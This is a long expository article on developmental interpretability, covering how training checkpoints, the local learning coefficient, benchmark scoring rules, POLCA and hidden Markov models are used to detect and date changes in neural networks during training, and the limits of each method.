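# Limits of developmental interpretability and the difficulty of measuring how neural networks change during training

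## What developmental interpretability measures, and the steps of a measurement

Developmental interpretability is the study of how internal structure forms in a neural network during training. Most interpretability researchers examine a language model after training to find out which parts do what. In developmental work, researchers repeat that examination at many points during training and compare the results, much as an embryologist explains an organ by the order in which its tissues appear. Nearly all the findings rest on curves that plot a measured quantity against training time, so their value depends on how well researchers can measure a network that is still changing.

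A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy example may have a few dozen of them and a commercial language model hundreds of billions. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them in steps. At each step, the network makes predictions on a small batch of data, and a formula called the loss scores how bad the predictions were. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. One step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of parameters, L is the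 loss on the batch and η is the step size. A long run takes many thousands of steps.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at different parameters, and sometimes the networks also behave differently on new inputs.

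### Why study the path

Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, argued in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, that people who look only at a final model tend to tell just-so stories about it. They find a pattern, such as attention that resembles a syntax tree, and assume that the model relies on it. But the pattern could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and no longer do what it did early in training, or it could be a side effect that never had a function.

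In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra described image classifiers that performed better when researchers intervened during training to prevent the formation of neurons that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. An observer who saw such neurons in a trained network would naturally conclude that the network needs them. Saphra also doubts that experiments on the finished model settle such questions, because switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French only because that neuron interacts with many other parts of the model. A structure and an ability appearing together during training is separate evidence for a link between them.

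In one case from her own research, the training history changed what she could claim. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, each with its own way of generalizing. They suspected that runs became trapped in different basins of the loss, but it was also possible that one cluster held slower runs that would reach the other in time. Distinguishing these explanations required checkpoints from during training, because the final models were consistent with both. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, although some other models did cross to the better cluster.

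Saphra did not claim that every question needs this treatment. The final model alone is enough to establish that a neuron responds to some property of the input, and a causal claim needs an intervention no matter how many checkpoints are examined. She only proposed running existing analyses on several intermediate checkpoints too, which she thought would take very little extra effort. That is fair when the analysis takes little compute and the model's checkpoints are public. For other cases, the obstacle she named in her interview with Quanta Magazine is that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

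Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper co-authored with Saphra, want the study of training to let people predict a model's properties before a run ends, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. They also point out that a theory of the training process would apply to any model the process produces, while an analysis of one finished network applies only to that network.

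### The 2023 agenda and the two senses of the term

The name comes from a research agenda published in July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023). It credited Saphra with the basic idea and added a bet that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, or sudden changes, to make these the natural units of study. It gave three reasons: other researchers had already reported such changes, they should be easy to spot, and they might recur across networks, as the same organs recur in every mouse. Hoogland and colleagues hoped to tell safety evaluators when a structural change had happened and which weights it involved, and in the best case to stop a training run before a dangerous capability had formed. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that they had undersold the case. He argued that an observer can extrapolate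 in the periods between transitions, so safety work most needs warning of the transitions themselves.

The agenda listed ways the bet could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure arriving gradually, or so frequent that researchers could not sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve most of the network, which would force researchers to reinterpret the whole model every time. Or the structures might form in transitions but not be enough to explain the final model. The plan set aside six months for a first round of checks on known examples. More than three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, finds that researchers still mostly match a change in a curve to an event they already know about, and that nobody has yet used the agenda's main measure to predict a transition in advance.

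"Developmental interpretability" has a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense covers any study of a network's internals during training. Kendiukhov (2025) uses it this way in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, which includes work with many kinds of tools. The narrow sense refers to the 2023 programme, which relies on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and on that theory's complexity measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Barez and colleagues reserve the name for this programme and put the attempt to forecast and steer training under "Interpretability Across Time". The broad sense is more useful for discussing measurement because a missing checkpoint or an unlucky seed affects every tool.

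The narrow programme is based at Timaeus, a nonprofit that Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others built around it. In 2026, Timaeus researchers and former staff of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Singular learning theory is one of several approaches Resolution is pursuing, along with methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Much of the broader work comes from academic groups and from EleutherAI, the nonprofit that developed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training.

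### Attention heads, circuits and induction heads

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers and keep a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates, for each token. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector there. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current vector.

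A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given the text A B C A, it predicts B. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of B carries the information "preceded by A". In the later layer, the induction head at the second A issues a query that matches this information, attends to B and raises the probability of B as the next token. The circuit also works for combinations that did not appear in training, such as an unusual surname that has appeared once in a document.

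Researchers could test other measures against the formation of induction heads, because it happened quickly and they knew both when it occurred and how the heads worked. Barez and colleagues report that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, the heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text.

### The local learning coefficient

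The LLC is a single number for a whole network, and it says how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Take parameters w* at a local minimum, a point from which no small move lowers the loss. Choose a tolerance ε and collect all nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. Call their volume V(ε). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, as the exponent in

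V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out, and cutting the tolerance to a tenth divides the volume by 10^λ. A lower λ means that more room remains at small tolerances: there are more directions in which the parameters can vary at little cost.

For the two-parameter loss w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. For the loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, substituting w = ε^(1/4)u turns the condition into u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ < 1, which describes a fixed shape. Each of the two coordinates contributes a factor of ε^(1/4) to the area, so the area is a constant times ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001 the areas are about 0.0003 and 0.037, more than a hundredfold difference. The multiplicity m exceeds 1 for a loss such as w₁²w₂², which is zero along both axes. The low-loss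 region has extra area where the axes cross, and the formula has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

For the models of classical statistics, λ is half the number of parameters. Many changes to a neural network's parameters leave the function it computes unchanged, and statisticians call such models singular. For singular models, half the parameter count is only an upper limit on λ, under the theory's usual assumptions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) argues that 2λ is the right way to count a network's effective parameters.

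The LLC does not measure curvature. Multiplying the first toy loss by 100 makes the valley much steeper and shrinks the disc to an area of πε/100, but the exponent is still 1. Murfet and colleagues show this for any loss of the form c₁w₁² + … + c_k w_k². The volume is proportional to ε^(k/2)/√(c₁⋯c_k), so the curvatures c₁ to c_k affect only the constant, and the exponent depends only on how many there are, k. Calling a minimum with a low LLC "flat" is therefore misleading, because "flat" usually means small curvature.

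The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that is the standard tool for measuring curvature, can also be the same for two losses whose LLCs differ. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an explainer on the LLC, compares w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ with w₁²w₂⁴. Both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The Hessian's rank still limits the possible values of λ. If r is the rank, the number of directions with any curvature, and d is the number of parameters, then λ lies between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4. The upper bound comes from *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. Both toy losses have r = 0 and d = 2, so their coefficients must lie between 0 and 1/2.

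The LLC also doesn't identify a mechanism. Two networks with different LLCs differ in some real way, but networks that compute quite different things may have the same LLC. In practice, nobody can calculate the volume for a real network, so researchers estimate λ from how much the loss rises when they add noise to a checkpoint's parameters.

The connection to phase transitions comes from an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible parameters and revises it as data arrive, rather than moving from one set of parameters to the next. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed that with n data points a region of parameters has a "free energy" of about nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest loss in the region. Regions with lower free energy get more of the probability. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B but a λ lower by 5. The two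 have equal free energy when 0.01n = 5 log n, at roughly 4,200 data points. The learner puts almost all its probability on the simpler region A well below that number and almost all on the more accurate region B well above it, a switch that the theory counts as a phase transition.

Actual training moves a single point through parameter space, step by step, and physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this and conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the shape of the loss governs both kinds of change. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the agenda later, called the relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent one of the theory's two missing pieces. So a jump in a training curve does not by itself show that a phase transition in Watanabe's sense has occurred. Below,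 "transition" means only a comparatively rapid change in some named quantity.

### The four steps of a measurement

A developmental study has the same four steps whatever tool it uses: saving checkpoints, computing a quantity on each, interpreting the resulting curve as stages or events, and drawing conclusions about other models. Any one step can fail even when the other three succeed, and each of the nine cases below concerns one or two of them.

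How often a training run saves checkpoints limits what later analysis can detect. If a run stores its parameters every 1,000 steps, a change that took 50 steps and one that took 900 can look identical, because both can fall between two consecutive checkpoints. Telling them apart then requires training the model again with more frequent checkpoints.

The quantity may be a benchmark score, the loss on one kind of text, the strength of a known circuit or the LLC. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, to isolate how much a model gains from the extra context. The number can reflect the instrument rather than the model. A score that gives no credit for nearly right answers can jump while the model improves smoothly, and an estimate of the LLC depends on the settings of the procedure that adds the noise. Barez and colleagues also note that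 a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, works less well at checkpoints other than the one it was trained on.

A developmental stage is a stretch of training between two boundaries. Researchers place these boundaries by a stated rule, such as where a smoothed curve levels off or where a statistical model fitted to several metrics switches from one hidden state to another. Different rules can divide the same curve at different points. Even when every reasonable rule gives the same boundary, that boundary only marks when the measured quantity changed, and behaviour may change before or after the mechanism underlying it.

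Researchers usually do a study to support a claim about other models, but they often have little evidence for that claim. Biderman and colleagues observe that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, they typically do not know whether it exists in the next size up, in a run with another seed, or at earlier steps of the same run. With only one seed, a researcher cannot tell which findings come from the training procedure and which from that particular run. Researchers who average over several seeds are choosing to treat the differences between runs as noise.

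## Sudden gains on benchmarks: when the score creates the jump

A sudden rise in a benchmark score can come from the network or from the rule that turns its answers into a number. Researchers have debated this mainly for "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper lists dozens of cases from published results. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters and well above zero from that size up. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better. The small models' flat scores did not indicate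 how well the large ones would do.

Each point on those graphs is a separate model, so the claim is about model size. Developmental interpretability needs the corresponding claim about training time, based on graphs whose points are checkpoints of one run. An argument about scoring applies to both kinds of graph, but a jump between two models of different sizes is not evidence that either changed suddenly during training.

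### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They started from the loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of the correct token rises smoothly too. An exact-match score, however, gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors at different positions are independent, a model earns the point with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

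| Probability p of each correct token | Average number of correct tokens | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct tokens to the average answer, but accuracy only reaches 11%. A further increase to 0.95 adds one and a half correct tokens and raises accuracy by almost 50 percentage points. A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter, because a model at p = 0.5 has about a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors at different positions are not independent, but the formula matched the general shape of the published curves.

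They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the scores on longer answers jumped. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement was smooth. It was smooth even under exact match once they generated enough questions to measure very low accuracies. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. In one family of small networks that compress and rebuild pictures, the average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

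Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can disguise gradual gains. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the score was still flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model makes a single choice and errors can't compound. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because the model gets the point once the right option has the highest probability, however small the margin. They rescored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities, and its jumps disappeared.

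The multiple-choice argument is weaker than the one about exact match. A single question flips from wrong to right at a threshold, but the average over many questions jumps only if many of them reach their thresholds at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would. The paper's most quoted figure is that exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases that Jason Wei had labelled emergent by hand. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible.

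### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size or training time. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and ran twelve benchmarks on the checkpoints. On each benchmark, the points for all three models fell on the same curve, so models with equal loss scored about the same regardless of their size or how long they had trained. Scores rose from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed.

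Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score (lower is better) had already been improving before the threshold, but they discounted this because the score can improve without better answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random guess averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option a quarter scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

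So all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the results on these benchmarks. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, after which scores climbed gradually. The climb would look even slower if plotted against training steps, because the loss falls more slowly as training goes on. Their checkpoints were also too far apart to catch brief events. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied formed in a small fraction of the interval between two of these checkpoints.

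The losses of individual tokens give more direct evidence about training time. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on one million tokens of held-out text through five training runs. Measuring this loss involves no threshold, yet on some tokens it rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across the runs.

Random seeds complicate both kinds of claim. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies populations of models trained on addition and tested on sums of a different length. At many sizes, the models split into a cluster that did well and a cluster that did badly. With only one run per size, the results can look like a jump because one model happened to land in the low cluster and the next size up in the high one. By picking seeds, the researchers could produce either a jump or a smooth curve from the same population. *Emergent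 Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness during training. In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size, sharp gains came at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task depends on. Averaging such runs would give a gradual curve, even though each run improved sharply. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also includes clusters of seeds and internal reorganizations among the discontinuities that remain after continuous scores smooth out others.

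### POLCA: splitting a smooth loss into its parts

Averaging over examples can cause the same error as averaging over seeds. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at evenly spaced times over 100,000 steps. Each skill takes 100 steps to learn and lowers the average loss by 0.001. The average loss then falls by 1 in a nearly straight line, even though the model learned each skill abruptly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation) to find such changes. Separating the loss by example is not enough, they argued, because one example may need several skills that the model learns at different times. POLCA therefore also separates it by the direction in which the parameters moved:

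1. At regular intervals during training, compute the direction in parameter space along which the average loss curves most, leaving out directions already chosen. This gives a small set of perpendicular directions. Discard any along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since these mostly reflect oscillation.
2. Between consecutive checkpoints, the parameters move from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. For each example x and direction b, compute ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩, the slope of that example's loss along b times the distance moved along b, and add a correction for curvature.
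3. Add up these amounts over time, which gives one curve for each example and direction. For each direction, drop the examples whose curve rose, and group the rest by similarity with a clustering algorithm that sets outliers aside.
4. Date each curve by the step at which it bends upwards most sharply, which for a falling loss is where a drop levels off. A cluster has a "hidden breakthrough" if its average date comes after the ordinary loss has flattened.

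If the parameters move 0.01 along b and an example's loss has a slope of −3 in that direction, b accounts for a drop of 0.03. If movement along another direction raises the loss by 0.02 at the same time, the example's ordinary loss curve drops by only 0.01. The directions together account for the full change only if they cover nearly all of the movement, and the researchers used 50 directions for a network with 9 million parameters.

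That network was a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, a task whose skills were known beforehand. Clustering the ordinary loss curves of the output tokens separated the digit positions but not the tokens that required carrying a 1. These tokens made up at most 51% of any cluster. With POLCA, they made up 97% of the best cluster, and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning one after step 1,000, rose from zero to 35.5%.

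The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because the baseline clusters the ordinary loss once, whereas POLCA clusters the examples again for every direction and reports the purest cluster. In a fairer baseline in the appendix, which used random directions, the best cluster was still 90% carries, so much of the gain seems to come from having many directions rather than from choosing them well. The choice of directions mattered far more for timing. With random directions, only 3% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs, compared with 35.5% for high-curvature directions in the same setting. The dating rule also always returns some step, because even a steady decline with a little noise bends most sharply somewhere. The rule assumes there was a breakthrough, so the evidence that the change was abrupt has to come from the shape of the curve.

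Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They began with 30 directions and dropped 4. In 22 of the remaining 26, they could label at least one cluster with a simple grammatical pattern, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some clusters had sudden drops along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Unlike with carrying, they could not check these clusters against a known list of skills, and they settled the final labels by hand.

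POLCA users must choose the directions, the spacing of the checkpoints, the minimum cluster size and the step after which a breakthrough counts as hidden. Kangaslahti and colleagues picked the clustering settings that worked best on the arithmetic task, where they knew the answer, and used similar ones for English. They say the main obstacles to using the method on larger models are the amount of computation needed to find the directions and the need for closely spaced checkpoints.

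### Hidden Markov models: dividing a run into states

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines the parameters instead of the loss. Hu and colleagues trained the same network with 40 different seeds and computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average, variance and L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). They rescaled each statistic within each run to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fitted a hidden Markov model to all the runs together. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of measurements from a system that is always in one of a few unseen states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and produces measurements typical of its current state. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity. The fitted model assigns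 every checkpoint to a state, and the routes between states form a "training map".

One task was addition modulo 113, on which small transformers first memorize the training examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, succeed on new ones, a pattern called grokking. The map had six states and several routes. Among the featured routes, the runs that generalized fastest went straight from the first state to the final one while their L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs passed through extra "detour" states after a smaller or larger fall. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long it took to succeed. That number is less impressive than it looks, because a run that succeeds late naturally spends more time in the earlier states. Hu and colleagues said that they were not forecasting.

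Their interventions are stronger evidence. When they added layer normalization, which keeps activations on a common scale, and used smaller batches, the transformer learned the task about 30 times faster and all the routes merged into one. When they removed similar stabilizing parts from an image classifier, its single route split into a fast one and a slow one. The forks therefore depended on the training setup, not only on the task.

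The method also revealed a difference that did not show in the training loss. Five public training runs of BERT, an older language model from Google, fell into a group of two and a group of three. The average weight initially rose in one group and fell in the other, though all five runs ended with about the same average weight. It is unknown whether this difference affected what the models learned.

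The fitted model can place a boundary between two states even when the network changes gradually. The unmodified image classifier trained smoothly, and all 40 runs followed the same path, but the fitted model still divided that path into five states because it has no other way to describe gradual drift. Rescaling adds to the problem by giving a statistic that hardly changed during training the same spread as one that changed a lot. The number of states also depends on which statistics are used. With the L2 norm alone, the same procedure gave 15 states instead of 6 for modular addition, and 10 instead of 5 for the image classifier. The stages researchers identify from LLC curves also depend on such choices.

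### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Papers have called each of these results a "phase transition". Wei and colleagues used the term for a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Hu and colleagues used it for any period in which the loss curve has an inflection and the model does not later fall back to chance. Both definitions describe the shape of a curve.

To establish an S-shaped curve, a researcher needs a continuous score, enough test questions to measure low values, closely spaced checkpoints and several seeds. But a very simple process can produce such a curve. One example is a "network" that multiplies two parameters, a and b, and is trained to output 1 using the loss ½(1 − ab)². If both parameters start at the same small positive value and follow the gradient in very small steps, the output s = ab obeys the logistic growth equation, ds/dt = 2s(1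 − s). The output rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although the network computes it the same way throughout, by multiplying two numbers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) draws a similar lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues, that an S-shaped score does not imply a transition in the physical sense and that researchers need continuous measurements from inside the network.

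A network's mechanism changes when it starts to compute its answers in a different way. To show this, researchers need to know what the network does before and after the change, and to test it by intervention. Switching off the new circuit should hurt performance after the change but not before. Whether the change is sudden is a separate question. Barez and colleagues note that in grokking, the circuit that generalizes grows gradually while accuracy on new examples is still flat. Similarly, a sharp curve can be the sum of slow changes in many attention heads. Barez and colleagues also describe a study by Angelica Chen and colleagues of masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. During a sharp drop in the loss, the models formed attention heads that follow syntax. Scores on a grammar test improved later, and suppressing those heads during training delayed the improvement,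 which is much better evidence of a new mechanism than two curves that bend at the same time.

The third meaning is Watanabe's switch of the Bayesian posterior between regions of parameters, which requires the later region to have a lower loss and a higher λ. If both were lower, the posterior would favor that region for any amount of data, so it would not switch. Showing that such a transition lies behind a jump therefore requires estimating the loss and the LLC on both sides of it. Finding a lower loss and a higher LLC after the jump would show that an ideal Bayesian learner changes its preference at some number of data points, but not that gradient descent moved when it did for the same reason, because a training curve is plotted against training steps rather than the number of data points.

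## Five stages in a three-million-parameter language model: how stage boundaries are drawn

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the loss and the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. They placed stage boundaries using the LLC curve alone, then looked for changes in the models that fit those stages. The LLC measures the "degeneracy" in the title, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy.

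### The language model

The first transformer is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and about 3.4 million parameters. It has no MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that follow each attention layer in most transformers, because Olsson and colleagues had already studied induction heads in such models. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and did most of the analysis on every tenth checkpoint.

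They estimated the LLC with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that adds random noise to gradient steps. The sampler starts at the checkpoint's parameters w* and takes 200 steps. Each step combines a move down the gradient, some noise and a pull back towards w*, whose strength is a setting called the localization strength, γ. After 20 such runs, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled parameters − loss at w*),

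where nβ is a fixed number, 21.7 for this model, that controls how strongly the loss constrains the sampler. If the sampled parameters have a loss 1 higher than the checkpoint on average, the estimate is 21.7. If there is a lot of room at low loss, the average rise is smaller and so is the estimate. Strictly, the LLC exists only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints from the middle of training are not minima.

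The LLC curve gave four boundaries and therefore five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
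| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each pair of consecutive tokens appears in the training data. These bigram frequencies give the best possible predictions for a model that uses only the current token. LM1's predictions were closest to these frequencies around step 900, when the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value.

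For LM2, setting the model's positional embedding (the parameters that encode where in the text a token stands) to zero made almost no difference to the loss before step 900, but made it worse afterwards. The model also improved at common n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens such as the pieces of the word "Python". The n-gram score is the average loss at the nth token of ordinary text divided by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams, so a general gain from having more context does not raise it. The score rose sharply for sequences of three and four tokens.

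The two halves of the induction circuit formed in the next two stages. During LM3, two heads in the first layer began to attend more to the immediately preceding token. During LM4, two heads in the second layer developed into induction heads, and the model became much better at predicting late tokens in a text than early ones.

The circuit fits the stage boundaries less neatly than the table suggests. The previous-token scores kept rising through LM4. Near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before any attention pattern changed, the weights of the future induction heads had already started to align with those of first-layer heads. So the circuit's beginning can't be dated to the boundary at step 6,500, which marks only where one measure of it starts to rise.

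LM3 is also a problem for the theory behind the method. The loss and the LLC both fell during this stage, which rules out a phase transition in Watanabe's sense. Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining such stages is an open problem. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post that accompanied the first version of the paper, calls the drop in LM3 "mysterious".

### The regression model

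The second transformer has about 52,000 parameters, including MLP layers, and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four numbers and y = t·x plus some noise. The hidden vector t is new for every input, so the model can predict y well only by working out t from the earlier pairs. The run lasted 500,000 steps and again had five stages:

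| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero, the best guess without examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, and more weights shrink to zero |
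| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

One possible explanation for the falling LLC in LR3 and LR4 is that many of the weights in the layer normalization modules went to zero. Once such a weight is zero, some of the parameters that multiply its output no longer affect the prediction, so they can vary freely, which lowers the LLC. But the argument strictly holds only for weights of exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how much of the drop it explains.

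The boundaries also missed some changes in the regression model. Its predictions for the later pairs stopped improving at about step 23,000, in the middle of LR2, while those for the early pairs kept improving until the end of the run. The researchers expected to miss some changes, because they think only large ones, such as learning to use the examples at all, affect the LLC enough to produce separate plateaus.

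### How the rule places a boundary

Hoogland and colleagues looked for plateaus, moments when the LLC briefly stops changing. By analogy with the Bayesian theory, they expected a network to settle for a moment between one major change and the next. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of a curve, to the estimates. This smooths out some of the noise.
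3. Compute the slope of the smoothed curve with respect to log t, the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero. Where the slope comes close to zero without crossing it, mark a boundary at the point where it is smallest, provided that it is below a chosen tolerance.

The paper lists four choices that affect the result: checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of t or log t, and the tolerance. It uses log t because the LLC, like the loss, changes more and more slowly as training goes on.

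An invented example shows how much the last two choices can matter. Suppose the LLC rises throughout a run at the rates below. Its slope in log time is the rise per step multiplied by the step number.

| Step | Rise per 1,000 steps | Slope in log time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20 |

The curve slows down twice, near steps 1,000 and 10,000. In log time with a tolerance of 3, the only boundary is at step 1,000. Raising the tolerance to 6 adds a boundary at step 10,000, and lowering it to 1 leaves none. In ordinary time with a tolerance of 1 per 1,000 steps, the only boundary is at step 10,000. A researcher could therefore report zero, one or two boundaries for the same curve, and could place a single boundary at either step 1,000 or step 10,000.

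Peaks and valleys do not have this problem, because a slope of zero is still zero after multiplication by the step number. In the language model, the LLC has a peak at step 6,500 and a valley at step 8,500. However, it rises on both sides of steps 900 and 17,000, so those two boundaries exist only because the slope there is below the tolerance. The same is true of two of the regression model's four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 126,000.

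The peak and the valley depend instead on the other two settings, smoothing and checkpoint spacing. The dip between them is only 1.57 deep, which corresponds to a change of about 0.07 in the average loss that the sampler measures. It lasts 2,000 steps, or 20 of the checkpoints used in the analysis. Heavier smoothing could flatten it, and a run with a checkpoint every 5,000 steps could miss it. LM2 and LM4 would then be either one long stage or two stages with a plateau between them, depending again on the tolerance.

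*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, provides some direct evidence of this sensitivity. Relaxing the tolerance for the regression model produced several more candidate boundaries. The paper also notes that LM5 might contain further stages, but draws no conclusion because the LLC estimates were noisy late in training.

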